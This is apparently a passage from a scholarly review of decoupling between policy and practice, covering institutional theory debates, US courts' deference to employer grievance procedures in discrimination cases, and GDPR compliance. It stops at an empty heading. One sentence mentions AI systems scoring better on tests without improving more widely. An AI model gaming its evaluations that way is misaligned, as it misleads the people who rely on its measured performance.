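Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling an ineffective policy "decoupled". Decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense concerns legitimacy, they argue, whereas an ineffective policy is a technical failure to be remedied by better design. They add that people often discover their goals by looking at the means they have, so goals are not fixed points from which means can diverge.

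Haack and Schoeneborn also object that the trade-off is static. A promise made for show can still change a firm. Critics quote the promise back, managers cannot easily retreat from it, and the firm gradually does what it said. Haack and Schoeneborn call this moral entrapment. On this view, a gap between policy and practice can be a stage on the way to compliance, and cracking down on it too early might discourage useful promises.

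Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replies that Meyer and Rowan themselves wrote of myths that present formal structures as rational means to desirable ends. He sees no reason to keep theories pure if combining them helps with real problems. He concedes that symbolic adoption may become real over time and that the parties' interpretations may partly converge. He denies that they will converge fully, because a complex field allows too many readings of the same rule and the parties' interests differ. For example, a firm that wants access to a market will still resent expensive pollution controls after years of dialogue.

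Regulators need to know about both gaps, so the dispute over the word matters less than the point about remedies. The two sides disagree less about remedies than they seem to. If inspection closed both gaps, there would be no trade-off. Their disagreement about time is more interesting. Moral entrapment depends on critics who can see that a firm has broken its promise, and behavioural invisibility deprives them of that evidence. Moral entrapment should therefore work best where conduct is fairly visible and people mainly disagree about what good conduct would be.

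Haack later helped to study this process over time, using a term he had criticized, "means-ends decoupling". *From Compliance to Progress* (Schembera, Haack and Scherer, 2022) follows efforts against corruption in Asia and the West. People in the two regions began with different ideas of good governance. Through public criticism, local reinterpretation and repeated adjustment of their expectations, they moved from strict compliance towards a shared idea of progress. Schembera and colleagues conclude that policy, practice and results may never fully match but that negotiation can produce "workable equilibria". This supports both the objection that decoupling changes over time and Wijen's doubt that it ends in full agreement. But the study traces how people's understanding changed, and agreement about what counts as progress does not mean that bribery fell.

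Even a statute's declared goal can be an uncertain standard for judging firms. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) point out in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that decoupling theory normally assumes policymakers are sincere. If legislators mainly wanted to be seen acting, a firm that achieves little of the declared goal may still have done what they wanted.

### How much evidence there is

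There is little research on means-ends decoupling. For *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) searched a business research database for articles published between 2000 and 2021. They found 219 and kept 60 that relied mainly on decoupling theory. Their table lists 31 entries under policy-practice decoupling, 17 under means-ends decoupling, and 12 under the shift of attention from the first to the second. Two of the 17 means-ends entries are duplicates, which leaves 15 separate works.

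These include a study of British police forces, where a policy of part-time working produced only a marginal increase in part-time posts, and another of a research consortium that missed its goal despite substantial resources. Jabbouri and colleagues find that the literature has not adequately explained why means-ends decoupling happens and has concentrated on sustainability and social responsibility. They did not pool the results statistically because the studies use such different methods. Bromley and Powell may therefore be right that means-ends decoupling is now the more common kind, but the review contains no count that would establish it. The effects of sustainability standards are also in dispute. Wijen cites studies that found benefits, modest benefits, no benefits and negative associations.

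A later study by Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, is more informative about causes. It compared two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. Managers at all four ranked regulation as the strongest outside pressure. The researchers took 13 social responsibility initiatives that the companies had carried out and asked whether managers and intended beneficiaries thought each had achieved its aim. Where the two groups disagreed, the researchers gave more weight to the beneficiaries' views.

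One mining company and the water utility mostly achieved their aims. Their local managers learned about conditions in each community and adapted the company's practices to them. The other mining company and the tobacco company collected information centrally and used it to standardize their practices. They paid little attention to the effects and mostly fell short. Four companies are a small sample, and a tobacco company may struggle to satisfy communities for reasons unrelated to its management methods. The contrast between the two mining companies is more persuasive, though it still relies on perceptions, which are a rough measure of results.

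### Is the trade-off inherent?

Wijen writes that institutions in highly opaque fields can never fully achieve their goals. This is partly true by definition, because he treats complex causes, varied practices and hidden conduct as the sources of opacity and derives the conflict between compliance and effectiveness from them. It remains unclear how many real duties have all three features, and how much a stricter rule changes compliance and how much it changes effectiveness.

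Some invented figures show how the cases differ. Suppose a regulator can write a loose, moderate or strict rule. Where inspectors can see what firms do, 90% of firms comply with any version. Where they cannot, 20% comply with the loose rule, 55% with the moderate one and 90% with the strict one. If the rule suits every setting, each complying firm delivers the full benefit. If causes are complex and conditions vary, a complying firm delivers 100% of the benefit under the loose rule, 60% under the moderate one and 20% under the strict one. Firms that don't comply deliver nothing. The share of the possible benefit that the public receives is the compliance rate multiplied by the percentage of the benefit each complying firm delivers.

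| Conduct | Causes and conditions | Loose rule | Moderate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Simple and uniform | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hidden | Simple and uniform | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| Visible | Complex and varied | 90% | 54% | 18% |
| Hidden | Complex and varied | 20% | 33% | 18% |

The regulator faces a dilemma only in the last row, where conduct is hidden and the problem is complex. The strict rule is clearly best when conduct is hidden but the problem is simple, and the loose rule is best when conduct is visible but the problem is complex.

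*Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness* (2022) reaches much the same conclusions by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. Behavioural opacity arises when people find an issue hard to interpret and act on, and systemic opacity arises when settings are complex, diverse and changing. Rigid standards work for transparent issues and for behavioural opacity but backfire under systemic opacity. Moderately rigid standards work best for issues with both kinds. The argument draws on a fisheries standard and a real estate standard, which dealt effectively with transparent issues but had limited success with opaque ones. This narrows the original claim considerably, because opacity alone no longer implies a trade-off.

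The figures in the last row can also change. If niche rules raised the benefit from each firm that obeys the strict rule from 20% to 60%, the total would rise from 18% to 54%. If enough firms adopted the goal as their own to bring compliance with the loose rule to 60%, the total would be 60%. The trade-off holds for a given set of rules and motives, and a regulator can sometimes change both.

In the four-company comparison, the companies that adapted to local conditions achieved more, but Athanasopoulou and colleagues note that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate. A manager at the successful mining company conceded that its many local initiatives might not form a consistent policy. An auditor who looks for consistency could easily give a less effective company a better report.

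### What a good outcome measure would change

A regulator that can measure the outcome well loses its main reason for strict rules about methods, because it can use performance-based regulation instead. A certifier that could reliably measure schooling and family income on every farm, and work out how much each farm had contributed to them, would not need to insist on cooperatives. Wijen accepts that the trade-off is less likely in transparent fields such as athletics, where strict doping tests need not undermine fair play. Even these tests are a partial measure, because they detect only what laboratories know how to look for.

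Partial measures bring back the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which effort shifts to whatever is measured. Similarly, AI systems can score better on tests without improving more widely. A measure also has to reflect what the firm did. A cocoa family's income depends on world prices and the weather as well as on a label's rules, so a regulator could know the income exactly and still not know who was responsible for it.

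The gap between means and ends can remain even after the trade-off is gone. Nestlé made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers, including local training, yet Athanasopoulou and colleagues report that many years later these efforts had not substantially reduced it. The failure could be measured, but there was still no method that worked. As in the earlier sanction model, penalties for bad results would do little to improve the results of a firm in that position.

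A measure that is too weak to judge one firm may still be good enough to judge a rule. Suppose that 500 chemical plants follow one version of a safety rule and each has a 2% chance of a serious accident per year, while 500 similar plants follow another version and each has a 4% chance. Over five years, the regulator should expect about 50 accidents in the first group and 100 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to luck. If the regulator assigned the versions at random, it could learn which works better before imposing it on every plant, though it would still not know which plants were only pretending to comply. The method fails for harms so rare that a whole industry may go decades without one.

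## How company practice becomes the legal standard

Since the 1960s, American judges have had to decide employment discrimination cases one employer at a time, whereas a regulator can compare accident rates across a thousand plants. Many judges came to accept an employer's policies and procedures as evidence that it had not discriminated, although employers had devised most of these themselves. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity.

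### A duty without a definition

The central statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not define discrimination. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) note in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* that neither Title VII nor any other federal statute on equal employment opportunity explicitly requires a particular office, policy or procedure. An employer in 1965 could easily see that it had to stop advertising jobs for white people only, but would have found it much harder to tell whether the law allowed a hiring test, a seniority system or a promotion based on a manager's impressions.

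In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) asked why a growing number of employers gave their non-union employees due process protections, such as formal procedures for hearing complaints. She could not attribute the trend to any direct government mandate or to union demands. She argued that law also creates a wider environment that changes how employers govern their staff, even where it gives no specific order. Employers that cannot tell exactly what the law forbids can use such procedures to show that they take it seriously.

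Edelman developed the argument in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a national survey of 346 organizations. She argued that civil rights law lets employers decide for themselves what compliance means because its principles are vague, it constrains procedures more than results, and its enforcement is weak. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), created by Title VII, could not sue private employers until 1972. Under these conditions, a visible structure is attractive because it lets employers answer the charge of indifference while leaving managers free to hire and promote much as before.

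Some of the new structures dealt explicitly with discrimination, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Others made personnel decisions more formal in general, for instance by requiring a written warning or the approval of several people before a dismissal. Both kinds spread over the first few decades after the Act, until a large employer without them looked negligent. Personnel managers and lawyers did much to spread them. The sociologist Frank Dobbin argues in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009) that personnel experts, more than legislators or judges, worked out what equal opportunity would mean in practice. Employers' lawyers assured clients that such structures would protect them from liability, and later made the same argument to judges.

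### Legal claims become management problems

Edelman used the term managerialization for recasting a legal duty in terms of business aims, such as efficiency, good morale and fewer lawsuits. This happens partly when companies handle complaints. In a 1993 study with Howard Erlanger and John Lande, she found that people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies tended to treat them as ordinary management problems, such as poor supervision or a clash of personalities. They aimed to restore a working relationship and seldom asked whether anyone had broken the law.

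Managerialization can serve an employee well, since someone with an abusive supervisor may prefer a transfer next week to a court judgment in three years. But it also makes discrimination even harder to measure, because the company's records no longer classify complaints as discrimination. If ten women complain about the same manager and the file records ten personality conflicts, nobody reading it will find a pattern of discrimination.

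The language of diversity had a similar effect on a larger scale. In 2001, Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita described how management writers had recast civil rights goals as "diversity management". According to Krieger and colleagues' summary of that work, the new rhetoric broadened what counted as diversity, so that differences in dress could be included alongside race. Under this broader definition, a firm could make progress on diversity without changing whom it promoted.

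Research reviewed by Krieger and colleagues found that some of these structures worked, notably plans with concrete hiring goals for which the organization was accountable, but many common ones did little. Firms also gave equal opportunity officers no real authority over the decisions that mattered. A judge who sees only that an employer has an office or a policy therefore cannot tell whether it works.

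### How grievance procedures entered the law

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Erlanger used the history of grievance procedures to trace the last step, from company practice into law. Personnel specialists promoted internal complaint procedures as a way to avoid liability. Employers adopted them to reduce costs and show compliance, and courts then adjusted their ideas of fairness to include them. Employers thus made the specialists' advice more accurate by following it. Meyer and Rowan would call the procedures a rationalized myth, but one that brought employers a real financial benefit once courts approved it.

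The Supreme Court's sexual harassment decisions show the change in two stages. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that its policy and grievance procedure should protect it because the employee had never used the procedure. The Court said these facts were relevant but not necessarily decisive. It observed that the procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. In 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court created a formal defence. If a supervisor's harassment did not lead to dismissal, demotion or a similar action, an employer could escape liability by proving that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided.

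The 1998 rule sensibly gives employers a reason to set up ways of stopping harassment early. It also requires the employer's care to have been reasonable, which should exclude useless procedures, but whether it does depends on how closely judges examine them.

*Working Law* describes these steps, from ambiguous statute to judicial approval, as a cycle. Once the structures are common, employees and their lawyers come to believe that a firm with the right procedures has complied or would be too hard to beat, so some claims never reach court. Judges accept the structures in the cases that do, and other employers learn from those opinions what to adopt.

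### Reading a thousand opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the judicial part of the cycle in *When Organizations Rule* by analysing a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They searched the legal database Westlaw and found 34,578 opinions from district courts, where federal cases begin, and 16,604 from the circuit courts that hear appeals. They sorted each group by date and took every fiftieth case, replacing any that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. They excluded the Supreme Court and cases under the disability and family leave statutes.

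Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how each opinion treated 45 types of structure. The coding distinguished three levels of influence:

- **Reference:** the judge mentions a structure.
- **Relevance:** the judge treats it as bearing on whether the employer discriminated.
- **Deference:** the judge infers from it that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

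Courts deferred to employers in several ways. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination partly because the dismissed man had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a reduction in force, although he was the only person dismissed. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1998), the court said that a rating system for choosing whom to lay off was adequate. Yet the employer had changed the system afterwards and had ranked the plaintiff much too low on one criterion.

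A clear example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a New York case decided just after the sample period. An employee who accused her supervisor of harassment argued that the company's complaint procedure was defective. Under the procedure, she was to report first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and it included no promise to protect people who complained from retaliation. Both flaws conflicted with the EEOC's guidelines on effective procedures, and the Supreme Court had counted the first against the bank in *Meritor*. The employee testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to use the procedure. The court acknowledged the flaws but called the guidelines non-binding and the fears "conclusory allegations", and ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do". An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2001.

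An employer could also win even when the court did not defer to it. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher said that his school district had forced him out because of his age. The court ruled for the district after examining how it had applied its disciplinary policy and finding that it had followed the steps properly. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the employer cited a rule against employing relatives to explain why it had refused a woman a promotion. The court ruled for her because it found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that her promotion would not have broken it anyway.

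The coders classified an opinion as deferential only if the judge did not examine the structure's adequacy at all, so the study probably understates how often judges accepted structures too readily. But the coders saw only the opinions, so they could not establish whether an employer had discriminated, and some of the judges who deferred must have reached the right result.

Deference became more common over time. Krieger and colleagues, who used the same sample, report that it occurred in 20 to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, they found no deference before 1980, but it rose to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

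Edelman's theory fits some of the structures in these opinions better than others. Formal grievance procedures appeared in 15% of opinions, equal opportunity offices or officers in 5%, and simple policies against illegal conduct in 4%. Performance evaluation procedures appeared in 29%, and restructuring or downsizing in 16%. The theory covers evaluation procedures, because employers formalized personnel decisions partly in response to civil rights law. It fits downsizing less well, since companies would reduce their workforces with or without Title VII. Krieger and colleagues say that deference to business practices like downsizing was far less common than deference to the other structures.

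### Deference and the problem of intent

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to company practices when plaintiffs lacked clout, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organization that they could not observe. The main example of the latter is intent. In a disparate treatment case, an employee claims that the employer treated them worse because of a characteristic such as race. Employers rarely write down such a motive, so the judge has to infer it from circumstances. A hostile environment case depends more on what people said and did at work.

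Judges deferred to structures even more often in disparate treatment cases than in hostile environment cases. This is surprising because the Supreme Court had given policies and complaint procedures a recognized role only in hostile environment cases. But the formal defence dates from 1998 and the sample ends in 1999, so for most of the period judges in harassment cases had only the looser guidance of *Meritor*.

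This finding matters most for unmeasurable duties because it connects deference to missing evidence. Judges seem to rely on organizational structures most when they cannot observe what they have to decide. If they simply liked tidy personnel policies, they should defer about equally whatever the legal question. In a dispute over unpaid overtime, a court can count the hours, so a good overtime policy is no defence if the timesheets show unpaid work. Where the question is an employer's motive, no record of that kind exists, and the policy may be the most concrete item in the file. Judges should be similarly tempted to defer wherever they must decide whether an organization's care was adequate and the result gives no clear answer.

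The European ruling in the Bulgarian data security case requires courts to examine the security measures themselves and puts the burden of proof on the organization. At least as written, this guards against courts accepting a policy without examining it. In an American disparate treatment case, the employee must prove discrimination, so accepting a policy unexamined helps the employer, which already has less to prove.

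### How much deference goes with losing

The 2011 study explained when judges defer. Krieger and colleagues then asked whether employers win more often when they do. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome. If $p$ is the plaintiff's chance of at least a partial victory, the relevant part of their model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \dots - 1.10\,D - 1.19\,A + 4.23\,I$$

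Here $D$ is the number of structures the judge deferred to, and $A$ and $I$ are the numbers the judge examined and found adequate and inadequate, respectively. The dots stand for the constant and the control variables. The controls include the plaintiff's race, sex and occupation, support from a union, government agency or public interest group, the type of claim, the stage of the case and the year.

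Each additional structure in $D$ multiplies the plaintiff's odds of winning by $e^{-1.10}$, or about 0.33. If a plaintiff would otherwise have a 43% chance of winning, the odds are $0.43/0.57$, or about 0.75. One act of deference reduces them to about 0.25, a 20% chance. The 43% is the success rate in the whole sample, including opinions with deference, so it is only a convenient starting point.

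| The judge's treatment of structures | Plaintiff's chance, starting from 43% |
|---|---|
| Defers to one | 20% |
| Defers to two | 8% |
| Examines one and finds it adequate | 19% |
| Examines one and finds it inadequate | 98% |

Other things equal, then, a policy that no judge has examined helps an employer almost as much as one that a judge has examined and found adequate. With its margin of error, the 20% estimate for deference ranges from about 16 to 26%, which easily includes the figure for an adequate structure. Deference was also more common. The average opinion contained 0.40 structures to which the judge deferred, against 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate and 0.20 found inadequate.

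A judge who defers to company procedures treats a firm that has only documents the same as one that also does the work. In the earlier sanction model, larger fines had little effect under these conditions. The last row of the table shows that an employer whose procedure fails an examination almost always loses something, so even a moderate chance of real scrutiny could give firms a strong reason to make their procedures work.

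### Do policies persuade judges, or excuse them?

A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then cite its policies to make the opinion look well supported. Deference would still be correlated with employer victories, even though the policies had not influenced the decision. Krieger and colleagues accept that we cannot tell from a written opinion how a judge reasoned, but they offer two tests.

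They first added a measure of each judge's political leaning, based on the voting records of the senators and president involved in the appointment. If conservative judges were using structures as a pretext for ruling against employees, controlling for politics should have weakened the link between deference and outcome. The coefficient barely moved, from -1.10 to -1.11. When they compared opinions by the same judge, which removes any fixed preference for employers, the coefficient was -1.17.

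The link was stronger among liberal judges. The estimates imply that each act of deference cuts the plaintiff's odds by about 80% before a fairly liberal judge (-0.5 on a scale from -1 to 1) and by about half before a fairly conservative one (0.5). Liberal judges may be more impressed by the outward signs of due process. This difference is less certain than the main result, because it falls just short of conventional statistical significance when the researchers drop the most subjective category of deference.

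For the second test, Krieger and colleagues kept only disparate treatment cases in which the employer had asked for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. In deciding such a request, the judge must draw reasonable inferences in the employee's favour. The rules therefore forbid the judge from inferring that an employer did not discriminate because it has a formal procedure. Krieger and colleagues argue that a judge who was consciously looking for a justification would avoid such an obvious error, especially since an appeals court could review the ruling. In these 450 opinions, the coefficient was -1.18, about the same as before. They conclude that most judges do not notice that they are drawing an inference.

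These tests make deliberate political bias an unlikely explanation, but they do not account for the strength of the claim. When a case is weak, the judge has little reason to examine the employer's procedures closely, and the employee will probably lose anyway. Judges also rule mostly on the points that the parties raise, so if an overworked lawyer never challenges a grievance procedure, the judge may both defer to it and rule against the employee. The controls capture some kinds of backing for the plaintiff but not the merits of the claim or the quality of the lawyer. A judge who wanted to clear a crowded docket also might not follow the rule on inferences. The drop from 43% to 20% therefore shows which cases employers tend to win, but it does not establish how many they would have lost under closer scrutiny.

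Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of cause is not essential to their theory. Even if judges cite the structures only as an afterthought, employers still learn from published opinions that having them is a good defence. This is right about employers' incentives, because a company's lawyer can read the opinion but can't know the judge's actual reasons. The reply is less satisfying as an explanation of what happened to the plaintiffs. If judges were only justifying decisions they would have reached anyway, examining policies more carefully would lengthen opinions without changing many results.

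The psychological explanation has some independent support. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court assumed that businesses generally act for a reason, so discrimination becomes the likely explanation once legitimate reasons are ruled out. Discrimination then looks like a lapse from normal business conduct, so anything that makes an employer seem rational also makes it seem innocent. Experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013), which Krieger and colleagues cite, found a similar reaction outside the courts. White people and men judged a hypothetical company fairer to minorities and women when its description mentioned diversity structures, even if they also read facts showing that those groups had fared badly there.

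### Evidence that loses its value as it spreads

A policy can be evidence that an employer is conscientious. If conscientious employers are more likely than others to have a grievance procedure, a judge should think somewhat better of an employer that has one. How much better depends on how many other employers have one, so it changes as the practice spreads.

Suppose, with invented figures, that early on 30% of fair employers and 10% of discriminating ones have a grievance procedure. Having one then triples the odds that an employer is fair. Once lawyers have recommended the procedure to everyone, 95% of fair employers and 90% of discriminating ones have it, and having one raises the odds by only about 6%. Lacking one becomes more damaging, because it now halves the odds that an employer is fair. Firms would then be right to feel that they cannot do without the procedure, even though judges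 should infer little from its presence. Westphal and Zajac's finding that early adopters of incentive plans were more often serious suggests that this pattern is realistic.

Judges should therefore have deferred less to these structures as they spread. They deferred more, which is the best reason to think they were responding to the structures' familiarity rather than their value as evidence. Another possible explanation is that employers' lawyers cited policies more often as more employers adopted them, but that would better explain why references to structures increased than why judges failed to examine them.

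The same reasoning reached the Supreme Court in March 2011, during oral argument in a case that women had brought against Walmart. Chief Justice John Roberts asked about a company that had a clear policy of treating men and women equally but left decisions to managers' subjective judgement. *Policies in Practice*, an article in the sociology magazine Contexts, responds that such a system could harm women as a class, and that researchers have found exactly those circumstances in many large organizations. The Court ruled that the women could not sue together, and the majority mentioned Walmart's announced policy against sex discrimination. But the Court based its ruling mainly on whether the women's claims had enough in common, so the case is weaker evidence of deference than *Leopold*.

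### What the theory leaves open

The two opinion studies use the same sample, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Their evidence ends in 1999 and covers only the last stage of Edelman's cycle. Other research supports the earlier stages, but no single study has followed a particular structure from a personnel department to a court judgment and also measured its effect on discrimination.

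In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, part of a 2019 symposium on *Working Law*, Catherine Albiston (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols become accepted, and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. Albiston co-wrote the 2011 study and is sympathetic to the theory, but the gaps she identifies are substantial. Given the evidence that some hiring plans worked, the theory needs to predict when structures will be empty and when they won't. It also explains why employers converge on common symbols better than it explains why they chose grievance procedures and not, for example, publishing pay by race and sex. Cost and managerial discretion are the obvious candidate explanations, since a grievance procedure is cheap and commits the employer to no particular result. The same questions apply to uses of the theory outside employment,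 such as Ari Waldman's work on privacy law.

Legal scholars disagree about reform. Supporters of "new governance", such as Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel, want courts to state general norms and give employers incentives to design their own ways to meet them. This approach resembles management-based regulation and has the same appeal, but it works only if someone can tell a serious programme from a cosmetic one. Krieger and colleagues argue that by 1999 federal judges had proved unable or unwilling to do this in about a third of opinions.

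They propose that judges let employees gather evidence on how a procedure works in practice, that plaintiffs' lawyers look for its defects, and that agencies tie any policy they recommend to tangible measures of its effects. The first two would probably help an employee like the plaintiff in *McDowell*, where the company's record of exceptions showed that the rule was a pretext. They would have done less in *Leopold*, where the plaintiff had already found the defects and the judge had acknowledged them. The EEOC had issued guidelines on what an effective procedure should contain, but they did not bind the court. Making such criteria binding would stop a judge from accepting a procedure that sends complaints to the harasser. But employers would then write procedures to meet the criteria, and a court would still have to find out whether anyone dared to use them.

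## Privacy law: duties interpreted by compliance staff and vendors

European legislators wrote compliance structures into privacy law, whereas American employers devised grievance procedures that courts later accepted. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires firms to keep records, assess risks and in many cases appoint a privacy officer. It covers all data relating to a person, including online identifiers such as a phone's advertising number. It also contains several precise rules, so researchers can study how firms treat clear duties as well as vague ones.

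### What the GDPR leaves to the firm

Four of its duties depend heavily on the firm's own judgement:

- accountability (Article 5), which means complying with the regulation's principles and being able to demonstrate it
- data protection by design and by default (Article 25), which means building safeguards into a product from the planning stage and, by default, using only the data that each purpose needs
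- impact assessments (Article 35), which a firm must carry out before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights
- the data protection officer (Articles 37 to 39), whom public bodies, and firms that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint and involve in all data protection issues

An inspector can quickly check whether a firm has a privacy officer or has done a privacy assessment, but it takes much longer to find out whether the officer can stop a product or whether the assessment ever changed one. Firms don't have to publish their assessments, so the people at risk seldom see them.

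The penalties for these failures are mostly lower too. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and half that for lesser infractions (Johnson, 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). Lesser infractions include breaches of the rules on design, assessments and officers, but not of those on consent, individual rights and transfers abroad. In the earlier sanction model, $F$ is therefore smaller for the duties where a regulator has the most trouble telling compliance on paper from real compliance.

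### Data protection by design, from statute to engineer

The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied the people who put these duties into practice. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) concluded that privacy law was following the same path as employment discrimination law, with symbols of compliance replacing real protection. He saw signs of all six stages of Edelman's process, from vague law, through professionals who think about risk to the company, to regulators who defer to what those professionals build. His material also shows how the duty of data protection by design shrinks as it moves through a firm.

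Article 25 doesn't specify what a well-designed product looks like. When Waldman wrote, Europe's data protection authorities had advised little beyond putting privacy at the forefront of product development, and scholars' definitions ranged from broad principles to norms borrowed from product liability. By October 2020, when the authorities adopted longer guidelines with examples, firms had been working with their own interpretations for more than two years. Waldman calls this a first-mover advantage, since courts and regulators usually rule only after long investigations.

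The privacy office interprets the law for the firm, often in terms of risk. The GDPR is concerned with risks to people, as all the privacy professionals and lawyers whom Waldman interviewed about this at two conferences knew. But one of them, a deputy general counsel, said that many of the programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organization, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Focusing on those risks can help, because the threat of a 4% fine gets an executive's attention. The difference between risks to people and risks to the organization matters less for a data breach, which hurts the company as well as its customers, than for a profitable use of data that customers never hear about. A privacy officer who objects to such a use may lose influence. One former officer told Waldman about serving two masters, the regulators and the bosses, and said that a chief executive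 could sideline an office that went too far.

Some of the work then goes to software vendors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, listed 51 of them in its 2017 directory and 192 a year later. One offered an automated privacy programme made up of policies and procedures, and another called its product "GDPR Accelerator". Waldman concluded from the demonstrations and marketing he studied that such products were almost entirely about making audits cheaper and quicker to prepare for. He objects that software narrows privacy to what a programmer can code. For example, a template can record that someone considered whether a torch app needs the user's location, but it can't assess their answer.

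App stores also interpret the law for firms. Krämer's *The death of privacy policies* draws on the disclosures of about 2.5 million apps. According to the paper, what an app tells its users depends on its contract with Apple or Google as well as on the GDPR.

By the time a statutory duty to build products that protect people's data reaches the engineers, it may amount to getting the privacy team's approval for a design. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." A former engineer at Google and Microsoft said that nobody wanted to stop creativity, and the first employee supposed that the privacy team hadn't wanted to either. Waldman adds in *Industry Unbound*, which is based on nearly four years of fieldwork, that small engineering teams working on narrow problems get used to thinking of privacy as someone else's responsibility.

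Outside assessments of privacy compliance can still depend on the company's own account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main privacy regulator in the United States, reached a settlement with Google in 2011 that required regular assessments by an independent third party. In the first report, the assessor concluded that Google's privacy controls were working effectively. Waldman read the redacted version and found that the conclusions depended almost entirely on what Google had told the assessor.

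### What the interviews can support

Waldman attended industry conferences, webinars and product demonstrations, sent out a survey, and interviewed people at technology companies and their vendors. He also drew on a 20-month series of interviews with privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. He worried that people would describe themselves too favourably, so he compared their answers with what the industry wrote for its own members in blogs and journals. This check makes his account of how privacy staff talk about their work fairly convincing.

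His recruitment of interviewees is a weakness. For the 20-month series he began with snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others, so the sample tends to follow friendships and shared opinions. He tried to offset this by recruiting at engineering conferences and through mailing lists. He met other interviewees at privacy conferences, and discloses that three of these paid for his travel. People who go to such events may care more about privacy than colleagues who don't attend, or may have more to sell. The interviews are therefore evidence that a practice exists, but not of how common it is.

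Waldman spoke to both of the former Google employees in 2016, about two years before the GDPR applied, so their recollections can't show how engineers responded to Article 25. The path from statute to engineer also combines the accounts of people at different companies, and nobody followed one product all the way through.

In one of the article's few counts, 11 of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said that the company documents everything to have a log "when someone comes after us". Their agreement is evidence about motive but very little evidence about conduct, because a firm that protected privacy scrupulously would keep the same log, which accountability requires.

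The most serious gap is that Waldman didn't measure outcomes. He didn't test whether firms with more checklists collected more data than others, or whether any firm collected less after 2018. He acknowledges that many compliance structures constrain abuse and that the trend towards empty ones isn't universal. His evidence supports the claim that a duty can lose most of its content inside a firm, but the larger claim that privacy law is failing because of this needs evidence about what firms do with data.

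The last stage, deference, is the least certain. Waldman says it was too early to judge how courts would treat the newer laws. The clearest sign of deference he found since then comes from legislatures. His later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* observes that more than 50 American proposals for comprehensive privacy laws were much alike, combining individual rights with internal compliance structures, many of which companies were already using. He argues that repetition had led everyone to see these practices as privacy law itself. Copying from the GDPR and California's law would also explain some of the similarity, but not why legislators found no other models worth copying.

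### Privacy officers who treated the law as a floor

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan formed a much more favourable view of privacy officers. They interviewed leading privacy professionals at multinational companies, including nine in their original study. As Waldman reports, these officers treated compliance with legal rules as the minimum their job required. Several called themselves stewards of data, and some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers, employees and society. On this evidence, a vague duty can benefit the public, because a capable officer can use the latitude to ask for more than a rule would have required.

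Waldman doesn't dispute that such officers are sincere, but he argues that their view of privacy often failed to reach the people who built the products. In an earlier study, he found that privacy officers thought about trust, while many engineers thought about giving users settings to choose from. The officers wrote company-wide protocols, but many engineers decided case by case and put speed and efficiency first.

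Both accounts could be true of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose people with a reputation for doing the job well, so their findings show what is possible more than what is usual. Waldman's reply depends on his own interviews with engineers, which have the sampling problems already described. Neither side measured what happened to anyone's data. One of Waldman's interviewees, a serving chief privacy officer, gave a reason to doubt that vague law helps even committed privacy officers. The officer said specific legal requirements would be welcome because they would make it possible to tell executives that the company had no choice.

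### What apps and websites do

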